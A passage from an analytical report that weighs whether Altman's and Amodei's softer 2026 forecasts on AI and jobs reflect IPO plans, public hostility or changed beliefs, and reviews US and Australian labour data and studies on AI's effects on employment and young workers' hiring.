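On the day of the conference, Fortune wrote in a headline that Altman and Amodei were walking back their prophecies "as they eye blockbuster IPOs" (initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public). The word "as" may mean only that the two things happened at the same time, but most readers would take it as a hint about motive.

The article does little to support that hint. Rogelberg mentions the listings in one sentence, saying that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public in 2026 at valuations of about $1 trillion each. Nobody quoted in the article blames the listings for the change of tone, and most of the article is about economic arguments and employment data. It also exaggerates how much Amodei had changed his view by leaving "entry-level" out of his earlier forecast.

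Others repeated the hint more firmly. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* said the change came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs". Its only listed source was Fortune, so it added no evidence.

Schneid reported in TIME that OpenAI wanted to raise its annual revenue from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030, and that Anthropic was in talks to raise $30 billion. These figures show that both companies badly needed investors, but they aren't evidence of what investors wanted to hear about jobs.

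### Public hostility to AI

Schneid also quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who offered a different explanation. Wildeford thought the industry, and Altman in particular, might be responding to Americans' negative feelings about AI. But he told TIME it was "hard to say" whether AI companies had changed their forecasts or were "just trying to change the narrative". His summary of the new message included a promise that AI would create "tons of jobs", which went further than Altman had in Sydney, though Altman came closer to that in July.

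The polls support Wildeford's premise. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Klein, 70 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Only 30 per cent were worried about their own jobs. If Quinnipiac asked everyone both questions, at least 40 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities but were not worried about their own jobs.

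In an NBC News poll reported in April, 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 per cent viewed it negatively. The question was about AI in general and did not mention jobs. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, pointed out that people also blamed AI for rising electricity bills and thought it dangerous for children. A more cheerful jobs forecast could therefore win over only some of the critics.

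Angelo was reporting on Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wanted the industry to change how it talked about AI. Lehane told the San Francisco Standard in April that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He said it was the job of OpenAI and the wider industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. He also mocked optimists who expected everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolours.

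The best evidence that OpenAI changed its message deliberately is that Lehane, one of its senior executives, publicly asked for a more positive account of AI less than two months before Altman gave one. But Lehane also complained that people had made extreme predictions that "haven't come to fruition". If he believed that, he was asking the industry to drop claims he thought were false as well as harmful.

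Lehane spoke shortly after a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Gizmodo's article about the Sydney remarks, *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job*, alluded to the attack by telling readers to put their "molotov cocktails away", and described Altman as doing "crisis management". Altman had an obvious personal reason to want people to be less angry. However, the manifesto authorities found after the attack warned that AI would make humanity extinct, according to Angelo, and a better forecast for office jobs does not address that fear.

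### Regulation, nationalisation and rivalry

Noah Smith gave a more political account in Noahpinion. Senator Bernie Sanders had begun warning about catastrophic risks from AI, and President Trump was reportedly considering a government review of new models before release. Smith admitted neither man was mainly concerned about jobs, but he thought public anger would encourage politicians of both parties to act against the industry.

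Job losses matter more directly to the debate about whether the government should nationalise AI companies, either by taking them over or by controlling them closely. Several senators had proposed that federal agencies study the idea. Smith cited an article in which the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued that some form of nationalisation might become "imperative" if AI displaced much of the workforce and a few companies ran most of the economy. AI companies weaken that argument if they convince politicians that people will keep their jobs. The industry took the possibility of nationalisation seriously, since Anthropic later included it among the risks it described to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

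OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation very well. Smith counts Altman among the business leaders who had talked publicly about nationalisation, and OpenAI's proposal to tax automated labour would be an odd way to stop politicians thinking about mass unemployment. But Smith claimed only that Altman and Amodei might accept a close partnership with the government but would want good terms, and that they would be more likely to get them if the government did not see AI as "a dangerous job-killer".

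Smith also suggested that OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for public sympathy. Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, although he noted that both are hard to compare for private companies. Because Amodei had given the loudest warnings about jobs, OpenAI could present itself as the company that wanted to help workers while its rival replaced them. Smith described this as one theory in circulation and did not say he had evidence for it.

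Altman's wording in Sydney fits the theory, because he attributed talk of a jobs apocalypse to "some of the companies in our space". But Anthropic's Amodei had sounded more optimistic three weeks earlier, so the contrast between the two companies was less sharp than it would have been in 2025.

OpenAI's documents had also changed. Smith counted two mentions of artificial general intelligence in its 2026 statement of principles, compared with 12 in the 2018 version. Altman's experience with email would not explain a change to the company's principles, which suggests that at least part of the change in language was planned. But the drop is weak evidence about jobs, because a company can use the term less for many reasons.

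### A wider change of tone

Altman was one of several executives who sounded more optimistic that summer. In the Wall Street Journal article *Big Tech Warned About AI-Driven Job Losses*, Bindley (2026) wrote that technology chief executives had been "striking a more optimistic tone" for about a month. Bindley's examples included Altman's remark to CNBC that the industry had underestimated how far it could "keep people at the center of everything". PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* dated Bindley's article to 6 July. The article also circulated as The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026), with a subheading that linked the change in tone to worsening public opinion.

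According to the newsletter Tech Brew, an MIT economics professor told the Journal that it was "simply bad business" to say that your product will destroy the economy. That is sensible, but it would have been equally bad business in May 2025, when Amodei made his forecast. The professor's point explains the change only if something made such warnings worse for business in 2026. Growing public hostility or the approaching share listings could have done so.

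Axios mentioned both in its own article on the change of tone, published on 30 June. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communication, told Axios that AI executives' public statements were "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego, too". Axios recommended paying attention to when executives and investors make their predictions.

The optimists' investments are also relevant. The main optimist in the Axios article was Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, who rejected "doom and gloom" about jobs. He had invested in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman had endorsed his new book.

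So many people may also have changed their tone at once simply because they were all looking at the same labour market. American unemployment was 4.3 per cent in March 2026, almost the same as in March 2020. Anyone who had expected large job losses by then had an honest reason to reconsider, whether or not they had shares to sell.

### The listings and the statements in order

Fortune's argument depends on timing. If the listings drove the change, executives should have become more reassuring as their companies came closer to going public.

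Anthropic was the first to move towards a stock market listing. On 1 June, six days after Altman's remarks in Sydney, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Confidential submission lets the regulator review a company's paperwork before investors or rivals see it. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026).

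Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, on 26 October. On 19 November it joined the Nasdaq after raising a record $81.3 billion in its IPO. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

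By late June, OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In September it set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors were interested, so it lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the beginning of December it still had not completed the smaller round, and it expected to list in the first half of 2027.

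| Date | Listings and fundraising | What executives said about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Altman: "We always find new jobs" |
| May 2025 | | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go |
| March 2026 | | Altman: a painful adjustment over the next few years |
| April 2026 | | Lehane asks the industry to explain AI's benefits better |
| By 3 May 2026 | | Altman: AI will "elevate", not replace, people |
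| 5 May 2026 | | Amodei: people will do the tenth of a job that AI leaves |
| 25 May 2026 | | Olah: "a real possibility" of very large displacement |
| 26 May 2026 | Press reports that both companies plan to list in 2026 | Altman: no "jobs apocalypse" |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits its draft registration | Altman: the industry underestimated people's role |
| Later in June 2026 | SpaceX lists; OpenAI considers waiting until 2027 | Amodei: "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss |
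| July 2026 | | Altman: "pretty sure" AI has created more jobs than it removed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI seeks $30 billion | |
| October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Altman: AI will take over "wide swaths" of current jobs |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists | |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's listing expected in the first half of 2027 | |

Altman had softened his tone before he spoke in Sydney. By 3 May he was saying AI would "elevate" people, according to headlines collected in the OECD's *AI Leaders Warn of Potential Mass Job Displacement Due to Automation* (2026), a page from the international economic organisation's AI incident monitor. His message therefore did change from March, in the weeks after Lehane's appeal.

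Amodei's remarks of 5 May fit Fortune's theory best. Lichtenberg reported that he was speaking at a briefing Anthropic held in New York for the finance industry, less than four weeks before the company submitted its draft. But Olah gave his warning at the Vatican only a week before the submission, and Amodei published his own in the same month as the submission. If Anthropic had wanted to reassure investors about jobs, those were bad weeks to bring up mass displacement.

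The theory explains OpenAI's case no better. Altman made his most optimistic claim in July, after the first reports that the listing might slip to 2027. In October, while OpenAI was struggling to raise money, he went back to predicting that AI would take over large parts of current jobs. However, he was speaking to business students and may have paid less attention to investors that day.

Such coincidences are also easy to find. Both companies spent most of 2026 raising money or preparing to, so almost anything their executives said came shortly before or after a deal. One could link Olah's warning to Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in the same way.

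In June 2023 Altman already expected people to "find a lot of new things to do", according to Fortune, and he was just as confident in January 2025. A listing planned for 2026 can't be the reason for what he said in 2023, and at most explains why he emphasised the reassuring half of his view in May 2026.

### What investors want to hear

Linking the change in message to the listings also assumes that investors prefer to hear that jobs are safe. They may prefer to hear the opposite, because a machine that replaces workers can be worth far more than one that assists them.

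Suppose an office worker costs an employer $80,000 a year. Software that makes the worker 10 per cent more productive is worth about $8,000 a year, while software that does the whole job is worth up to $80,000. If OpenAI could charge the full value, it would reach its revenue target of $280 billion by assisting 35 million such workers or by replacing 3.5 million. Investors could find either plan attractive, but replacing workers would require only a tenth as many sales.

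Many AI companies have made the second pitch. Klein described a billboard outside the New York Times offices on which an AI company urged employers to "Stop Hiring Humans". Smith thought that talk of replacing humanity appealed to investors and corporate customers who hoped to eliminate labour costs. Angelo similarly wrote that warnings about jobs might help justify some AI companies' high valuations.

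Altman's remarks in March 2026 show that a warning can also be a sales pitch. He said AI agents would soon handle tasks lasting several weeks, as a senior employee would, and described Indian entrepreneurs trying to build "zero person" start-ups. Fortune reported this on 12 March, the day after he appeared at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock. Such a forecast might frighten workers but would probably encourage someone deciding whether to pay for data centres.

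A desire to please investors could explain both the gloomy statements and the cheerful ones, so it does little to explain why the message changed. Public hostility better explains why it became more cheerful, since voters who fear for their work have little reason to welcome a promise to eliminate jobs.

The two motives overlap, because investors worry about public hostility too. In August, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was answering questions from potential investors, and the prospectus was expected to say that the public was fearful and upset about AI, according to a CNBC report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. A backlash that leads to strict regulation or cancelled data centres would cost shareholders money. A listing could therefore make executives more careful about what they say to voters, even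 if investors like the idea of replacing workers.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company going public can still warn about AI's risks. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the section lists job displacement only as a possible cost to the company. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk from them, so its lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely ones.

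The prospectus also reveals a reason for executives to say less in public. Anthropic told investors that its own statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Someone who loses a job could, for example, quote Amodei's forecasts in court as proof that the company knew its technology could put people out of work. The prospectus lists many risks, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was writing about AI safety, but a company that softens its language on extinction could do the same on employment.

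### Telling a changed belief from a changed message

Altman would probably have said the same thing in Sydney whether he had become more optimistic or was as worried as before but wanted to calm voters, so neither the speech alone nor its date shows which was true.

OpenAI's internal forecasts would be the best evidence of why Altman's message changed. A company planning its sales to employers has good reason to estimate how many staff those employers will need. Altman probably changed his mind if the company's private estimates of job losses fell during the winter, before Lehane asked for a better message, and probably changed only the message if they stayed the same while his speeches became more cheerful. Such documents rarely become public unless a court orders their release.

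OpenAI will have to publish a prospectus before it lists. Its account of where future revenue will come from would be more informative than a warning about job displacement in the section on risks, which lawyers would probably include whatever Altman believed. If OpenAI expects most of its growth to come from customers cutting their payrolls, it does not believe its public message that AI will assist workers.

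Comparing what OpenAI tells different audiences in the same month could also help test this argument. If its sales staff promise a bank that it can manage with fewer employees while Altman tells a television audience that people will stay at the centre of everything, the message depends on the audience. Both claims could be true of different jobs, so the comparison would have to cover the same occupation.

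Altman could provide some evidence that he believes his new forecast by attaching a number and a date to it. For example, he could predict that American employment in customer support will fall by less than 20 per cent by the end of 2028. He would be risking an embarrassing failure soon after OpenAI's listing, and would consider that risk small only if he believed the forecast. So far he has avoided such commitments, both when he was pessimistic about jobs and since he became optimistic, so his vagueness is weak evidence of whether he is sincere.

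Altman's response to bad news would be harder to fake. If entry-level hiring fell sharply and he admitted it while OpenAI was still trying to sell shares, he would be following the evidence even though it hurt his interests. His October remarks are slight evidence that he would do this, because both OpenAI and the industry had reasons to reassure people at the time.

On the evidence available by December 2026, public hostility probably influenced how Altman spoke, and Lehane's appeal strongly suggests that OpenAI considered the effect of his words. The case that the planned listing caused the change is much weaker. Either motive could have led him to repeat the reassuring half of his long-held view more often, without making a forecast he thought was false. But that would not explain his admission that he had expected heavier job losses by May.

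## Whether AI has changed employment as a whole

Employment had not collapsed by the end of 2026, but it is harder to tell whether AI had changed it at all. The loss of a few hundred thousand jobs would barely register in national statistics, though it would matter a great deal to the people who held them.

### The latest official figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by 178,000, which may explain the fall.

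| | United States, November 2026 | Australia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Number unemployed | 6.9 million | 753,700 |
| Change in employment over the month | −6,000 | −43,500 |
| Share of the adult population in work | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Share in work or looking for it | 61.8% | 66.6% |

The American rates come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) and the Australian ones from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026).

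American employment grew slowly in 2026, by an average of 71,000 jobs a month. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even the 47,000 a month of the previous three months was probably enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that employers laid off only 1 per cent of their staff in September and that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record. Technology companies' announced cuts had not raised the national layoff rate.

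Australia's figures were more worrying. Unemployment rose from 4.4 per cent in June to 4.9 per cent in October, the highest rate for five years, according to Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026). Employment fell by about 83,000, or 0.6 per cent, over September and October. The Reserve Bank of Australia raised interest rates on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Employment Falls 43,500 While Trend Employment Adds 7,200* (2026), but that was too late to explain October's fall in employment.

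Two bad months are not enough to show a collapse in Australian employment, which in September was still 1.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate at 4.7% in September* (2026). These national totals also can't show whether AI contributed to the fall, because they don't separate workers whose jobs AI could affect from everyone else.

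### The Yale and Brookings study

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, makes that separation for the United States, working with researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Neither organisation sells AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations most at risk would be shrinking.

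The researchers therefore studied the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. A simple way to measure change in this mix is to add up the changes in every share, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. Suppose office workers fall from 30 to 25 per cent of the workforce, factory workers rise from 20 to 25 per cent and shop workers stay at 50 per cent. The changes add up to 10 points, so the mix has changed by 5 points. Five in every hundred workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

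The researchers found that the mix of jobs changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than in similar periods after the introduction of computers and the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so AI was probably not the main cause. A job's exposure is defined in the study as the share of its tasks on which ChatGPT could save significant time, and the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure barely changed.

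The Budget Lab also looks at people who have lost their jobs. If AI were causing these job losses, more of the unemployed should come from occupations highly exposed to AI, and those people should take longer to find work. The researchers found no rise in AI exposure among the unemployed.

When Altman spoke in Sydney, the lab's results ran to March 2026. They showed no meaningful change in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed, The Next Web reported. In February the lab had added Anthropic's data on how people use its AI, but its conclusion stayed the same. The results to June were much the same, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. On 14 October the lab again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI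 as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Next Web added that Brookings had "reached a similar conclusion". If it meant the Brookings article described here, whose headline it nearly repeats, it counted the same study twice, and the Brookings conclusion is not independent confirmation.

Brookings acknowledges that its method could miss small, early job losses, though it would detect very large ones. A jobs apocalypse would be large enough to detect, so the study is strong evidence that none had happened by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, because computers and the internet took decades to change work. If AI's effect after three years resembles theirs at the same stage, AI could still change work as much as they eventually did.

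The unemployment test may also miss the people most affected by a fall in junior hiring. Researchers classify unemployed people by their previous occupation, and graduates who have never had a job don't have one.

The blogger Dave Friedman objects that the study relies on outdated job categories, which can't show how AI changes the tasks within a job. He is right about the categories, but his objection gives little support to the forecast of a jobs apocalypse, because employment doesn't change if accountants do different tasks and all keep their jobs. The categories do hide the loss of junior jobs, because a firm that replaces two junior accountants with two senior ones still employs the same number of accountants.

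### Unemployment in exposed and less exposed jobs

Axios, citing Stanford researchers, reported in May 2026 that the rise in unemployment since 2023 had been "predominantly" in the sectors least exposed to AI. In July, three other researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, including a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, published figures showing a much smaller difference in *What is really happening to jobs*. They divided workers into fifths by their occupation's exposure to AI and found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.85 percentage points in the least exposed fifth and 0.77 points in the most exposed.

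The July figures also classify people by occupation, which suits the question better than classifying them by sector. For example, a receptionist at a building firm has a job that is highly exposed to AI, even though the construction sector as a whole has little exposure.

A gap of 0.08 points is too small to mean much. The Stanford researchers concluded that the whole labour market had weakened and that AI was not the main reason. Their conclusion is the most natural reading, but it assumes that both groups would have fared equally without AI. Manual workers usually suffer more than office workers when the economy slows. If the slowdown alone would have raised unemployment by 0.85 points among the least exposed and by only 0.5 among the most exposed, AI could account for the remaining 0.27 points of the increase among the most exposed.

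Two other sources find no general effect but some harm to particular groups of workers. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) detected no AI-related job loss in the state's overall unemployment claims. But claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May 2026. Claims also rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) likewise found no widespread displacement in records from the payroll company ADP, although young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind. Total employment in those records grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026).

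### Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month

Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had removed a net total of about 16,000 American jobs a month over the previous year, with young and entry-level workers bearing most of the loss, 华尔街见闻 reported in July 2026. Goldman benefits from enthusiasm about AI because it sells advice to investors and earns fees from companies that raise money. But the estimate fits poorly with the optimism of Goldman's own chief executive, David Solomon, which makes the estimate a little more credible.

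Goldman's estimate that AI removes 16,000 jobs a month is compatible with Yale's failure to find an effect. Roughly 165 million Americans have jobs, and AI would be removing 192,000 a year, or just over 0.1 per cent. Ordinary measurement error is larger than that. The government first reported that employers had added 60,000 jobs in September 2026 and later cut the figure to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily. That revision was more than three times Goldman's monthly estimate.

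In their outlook for 2027, Goldman's economists predicted one more year of little hiring and little firing before displacement began to have a larger effect. There is some precedent for such a delay. Lichtenberg reported that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. The effects of automation on those jobs would have been much less visible in the years between.

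### Firms that buy AI

An accounting firm that uses AI all day gets the same exposure score as one that has never tried it. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, avoided this problem by looking at what 21,559 American firms paid for AI. Their study found the 10.2 per cent growth among the heaviest spenders. Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, supplied the spending records. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimated each firm's staff from online professional profiles.

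The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then separated the third of adopters that spent the most per employee from the rest.

| | Non-adopters | Lighter spenders | Heaviest spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
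| Initial monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated effect of adoption on staff numbers | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

Adopters were growing faster than other firms even before they adopted AI, so a direct comparison would have overstated AI's effect. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that had not yet started spending on AI but would later spend at a similar rate. The estimated effects are averages over the first two years after adoption.

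The lighter spenders matter more for national employment because they employ about 770,000 workers, compared with 44,000 at the heaviest spenders, estimated by multiplying the number of firms by their average staff. For the lighter spenders, the margin of error runs from a 3.7 per cent loss of jobs to a 2.6 per cent gain, so AI could have been cutting or adding jobs there without the study detecting it.

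Even the growth at the heaviest spenders may not be due to AI. The method works only if early and late adopters would have grown at the same pace without AI. Yet in 3 of the 11 months before adoption that the researchers checked, staff numbers in the two groups already differed by more than chance would normally explain. A start-up that has just raised money tends to hire and buy software at the same time, and 34 per cent of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5 per cent of non-adopters.

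The effect also looks too large to come from AI spending that began at $34 a month per employee. By the study's estimates, staff numbers were about 32 per cent higher after 18 months and 57 per cent higher after two years. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that firms gradually learn to use AI well, but it seems more likely that ambitious firms bought AI because they were planning to expand. The study also drops a firm from any month in which it has fewer than five staff or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, so some firms that failed would have disappeared from the results.

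Ramp has an interest in good news about AI because its business depends on company spending. But the researchers were open about the weaknesses and published the checks that count against their main result.

Surveys of businesses find much smaller effects. Only 5 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses, according to SIEPR. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that 78 per cent of American firms were using AI, with little effect on employment so far. The executives surveyed expected AI to reduce their staff by 1.2 per cent over the next three years. Across the American workforce, that would be about 2 million jobs, or 55,000 a month, which is more than three times Goldman's estimate of current losses but still far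 from a collapse.

### Job advertisements

The figures most favourable to Altman's claim came from job advertisements. Axios reported in May that openings for software engineers on the jobs site Indeed had risen by more than 18 per cent in a year, while openings overall had fallen by 4.3 per cent. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, so if it were about to end their profession, their vacancies should have been among the first to disappear.

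However, software vacancies had fallen steeply in 2022 and 2023. If a site had 100 software advertisements at the peak and 50 at the bottom, an 18 per cent rise would bring the number only to 59. Employers also leave some vacancies unfilled, so more advertisements do not necessarily mean more jobs. The job site Indeed earns money from employers who advertise, which gives it a reason to publicise signs of demand, but SIEPR also cites Indeed's research as evidence that developer vacancies had grown faster than others over the past year.

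LinkedIn's chief economist said that AI had led to around 1.3 million new job postings, according to Axios. LinkedIn sells recruitment services and belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI. The figure doesn't count jobs lost to AI, so it can't show whether AI created more jobs than it removed. It is also small compared with normal hiring. American employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026. At that rate, even if every posting were American and led to a new job within a year, the postings would make up only about 2 per cent of a year's hiring.

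### Jobs that nobody was hired to do

The strongest evidence of a hidden effect concerns people whom companies never hired. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, described a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. By the report's count, America had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

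The fall of 700,000 is stronger evidence than the shortfall of 1.5 million, because the shortfall depends on assuming that a pre-pandemic trend would have continued. But the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had changed how they worked. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

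Rising interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic fit the timing better than AI does. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates hurt technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic and relied on cheap borrowing to grow. The Decoder cited a study by researchers at several universities which found that the trouble for programmers and copywriters began in early 2022.

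Other changes in the economy can hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one. If employers create 50,000 fewer jobs a month because of AI, but low immigration means 50,000 fewer people start looking for work each month, the unemployment rate doesn't change. With net immigration near zero, America's 4.0 per cent unemployment rate is therefore less reassuring than the same rate would have been a few years earlier.

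AI may also reduce pay before it reduces employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using Anthropic's data on which tasks people give to its AI. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7 per cent lower, with the largest declines among low earners, but the number of jobs did not detectably change. They concluded that employers were keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. Both work for Apollo, an investment firm. Slok had predicted that AI would expand employment in office professions, but they found no sign of that by 2025.

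Some of AI's effects on employment may not have begun. Brookings expects the greatest risk to jobs to come when firms redesign whole processes around AI, which is a bigger step than giving staff a chatbot. About half of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot involved helping people with their work, but 77 per cent of the tasks that businesses sent to the same AI through their own software were meant to automate work. As more companies connect their software to AI, past employment figures will become a worse guide to future employment.

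### Testing the claim that AI has created jobs

Rising employment does not confirm Altman's July claim that AI had created more jobs than it had removed, because employment might have risen faster without AI. If AI removed 16,000 jobs a month throughout 2026, as Goldman estimated for the year before, employment would have grown by an average of 87,000 jobs a month without it, instead of 71,000.

The clearest gains have come from building data centres, which Goldman found had created 200,000 American jobs since 2022, according to 华尔街见闻. At the rate of job loss Goldman estimates, AI would offset that gain in a little over a year, unless the estimate already includes those jobs. The true gain is probably smaller than 200,000, since many electricians who wire data centres would otherwise be wiring houses or factories.

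A survey supports Altman more directly. In the summer of 2026, YouGov polled 1,250 American workers for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross who also runs a consultancy on responsible AI. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

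Six per cent of American workers is about 10 million people, nearly eight times the number of postings that LinkedIn attributed to AI, so many respondents were probably thinking of ordinary jobs that now involve AI. The reported losses also look too high. Three per cent is about 5 million people, and at Goldman's net rate of 16,000 a month, AI would take about 26 years to remove that many jobs. The survey also leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, because people can't report losing them, and Burning Glass thinks this kind of loss is the most common.

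Of these estimates, only Goldman's counts both job gains and job losses, and it contradicts Altman by showing a small net loss. It is too rough to prove him wrong, because a modest error in either count could turn that loss into a small gain. The Yale results don't support him either, because an effect too small to detect could be positive or negative. Altman may turn out to be right, but nothing published by December 2026 justified being "pretty sure".

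## Whether AI has reduced the hiring of young office workers

Altman's admission in Sydney was about entry-level white-collar jobs, and national employment totals are too broad to test it. Better evidence comes from records that identify workers by age, seniority and occupation. These show that employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other workers since late 2022, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

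### The Stanford payroll study

The most influential evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. They used ADP's payroll records to follow full-time staff at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million people in the sample each month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of which tasks language models could affect.

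Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. If each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the other group's 110. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is this gap between the two groups, not the fall in employment in the exposed occupations.

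Older workers in exposed jobs did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent, so employers were not simply cutting back on these occupations. Resignations and dismissals became less common among young workers, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so the difference in young workers' employment came from hiring.

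The losses were also larger in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them than where they mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson's explanation, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is that AI has the kind of knowledge that inexperienced graduates rely on but lacks what people learn on the job. For example, a trainee accountant who knows the rules competes with AI more directly than a colleague who also knows which clients tend to hide their debts.

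The study's headline figure has changed twice, partly because its method changed. In August 2025 *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put the decline at 13 per cent, and that November Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised it to 16 per cent. Both figures came from comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. The 19 per cent figure leaves out this adjustment, so comparing it with the original 13 per cent exaggerates how much the decline worsened. Without the adjustment, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

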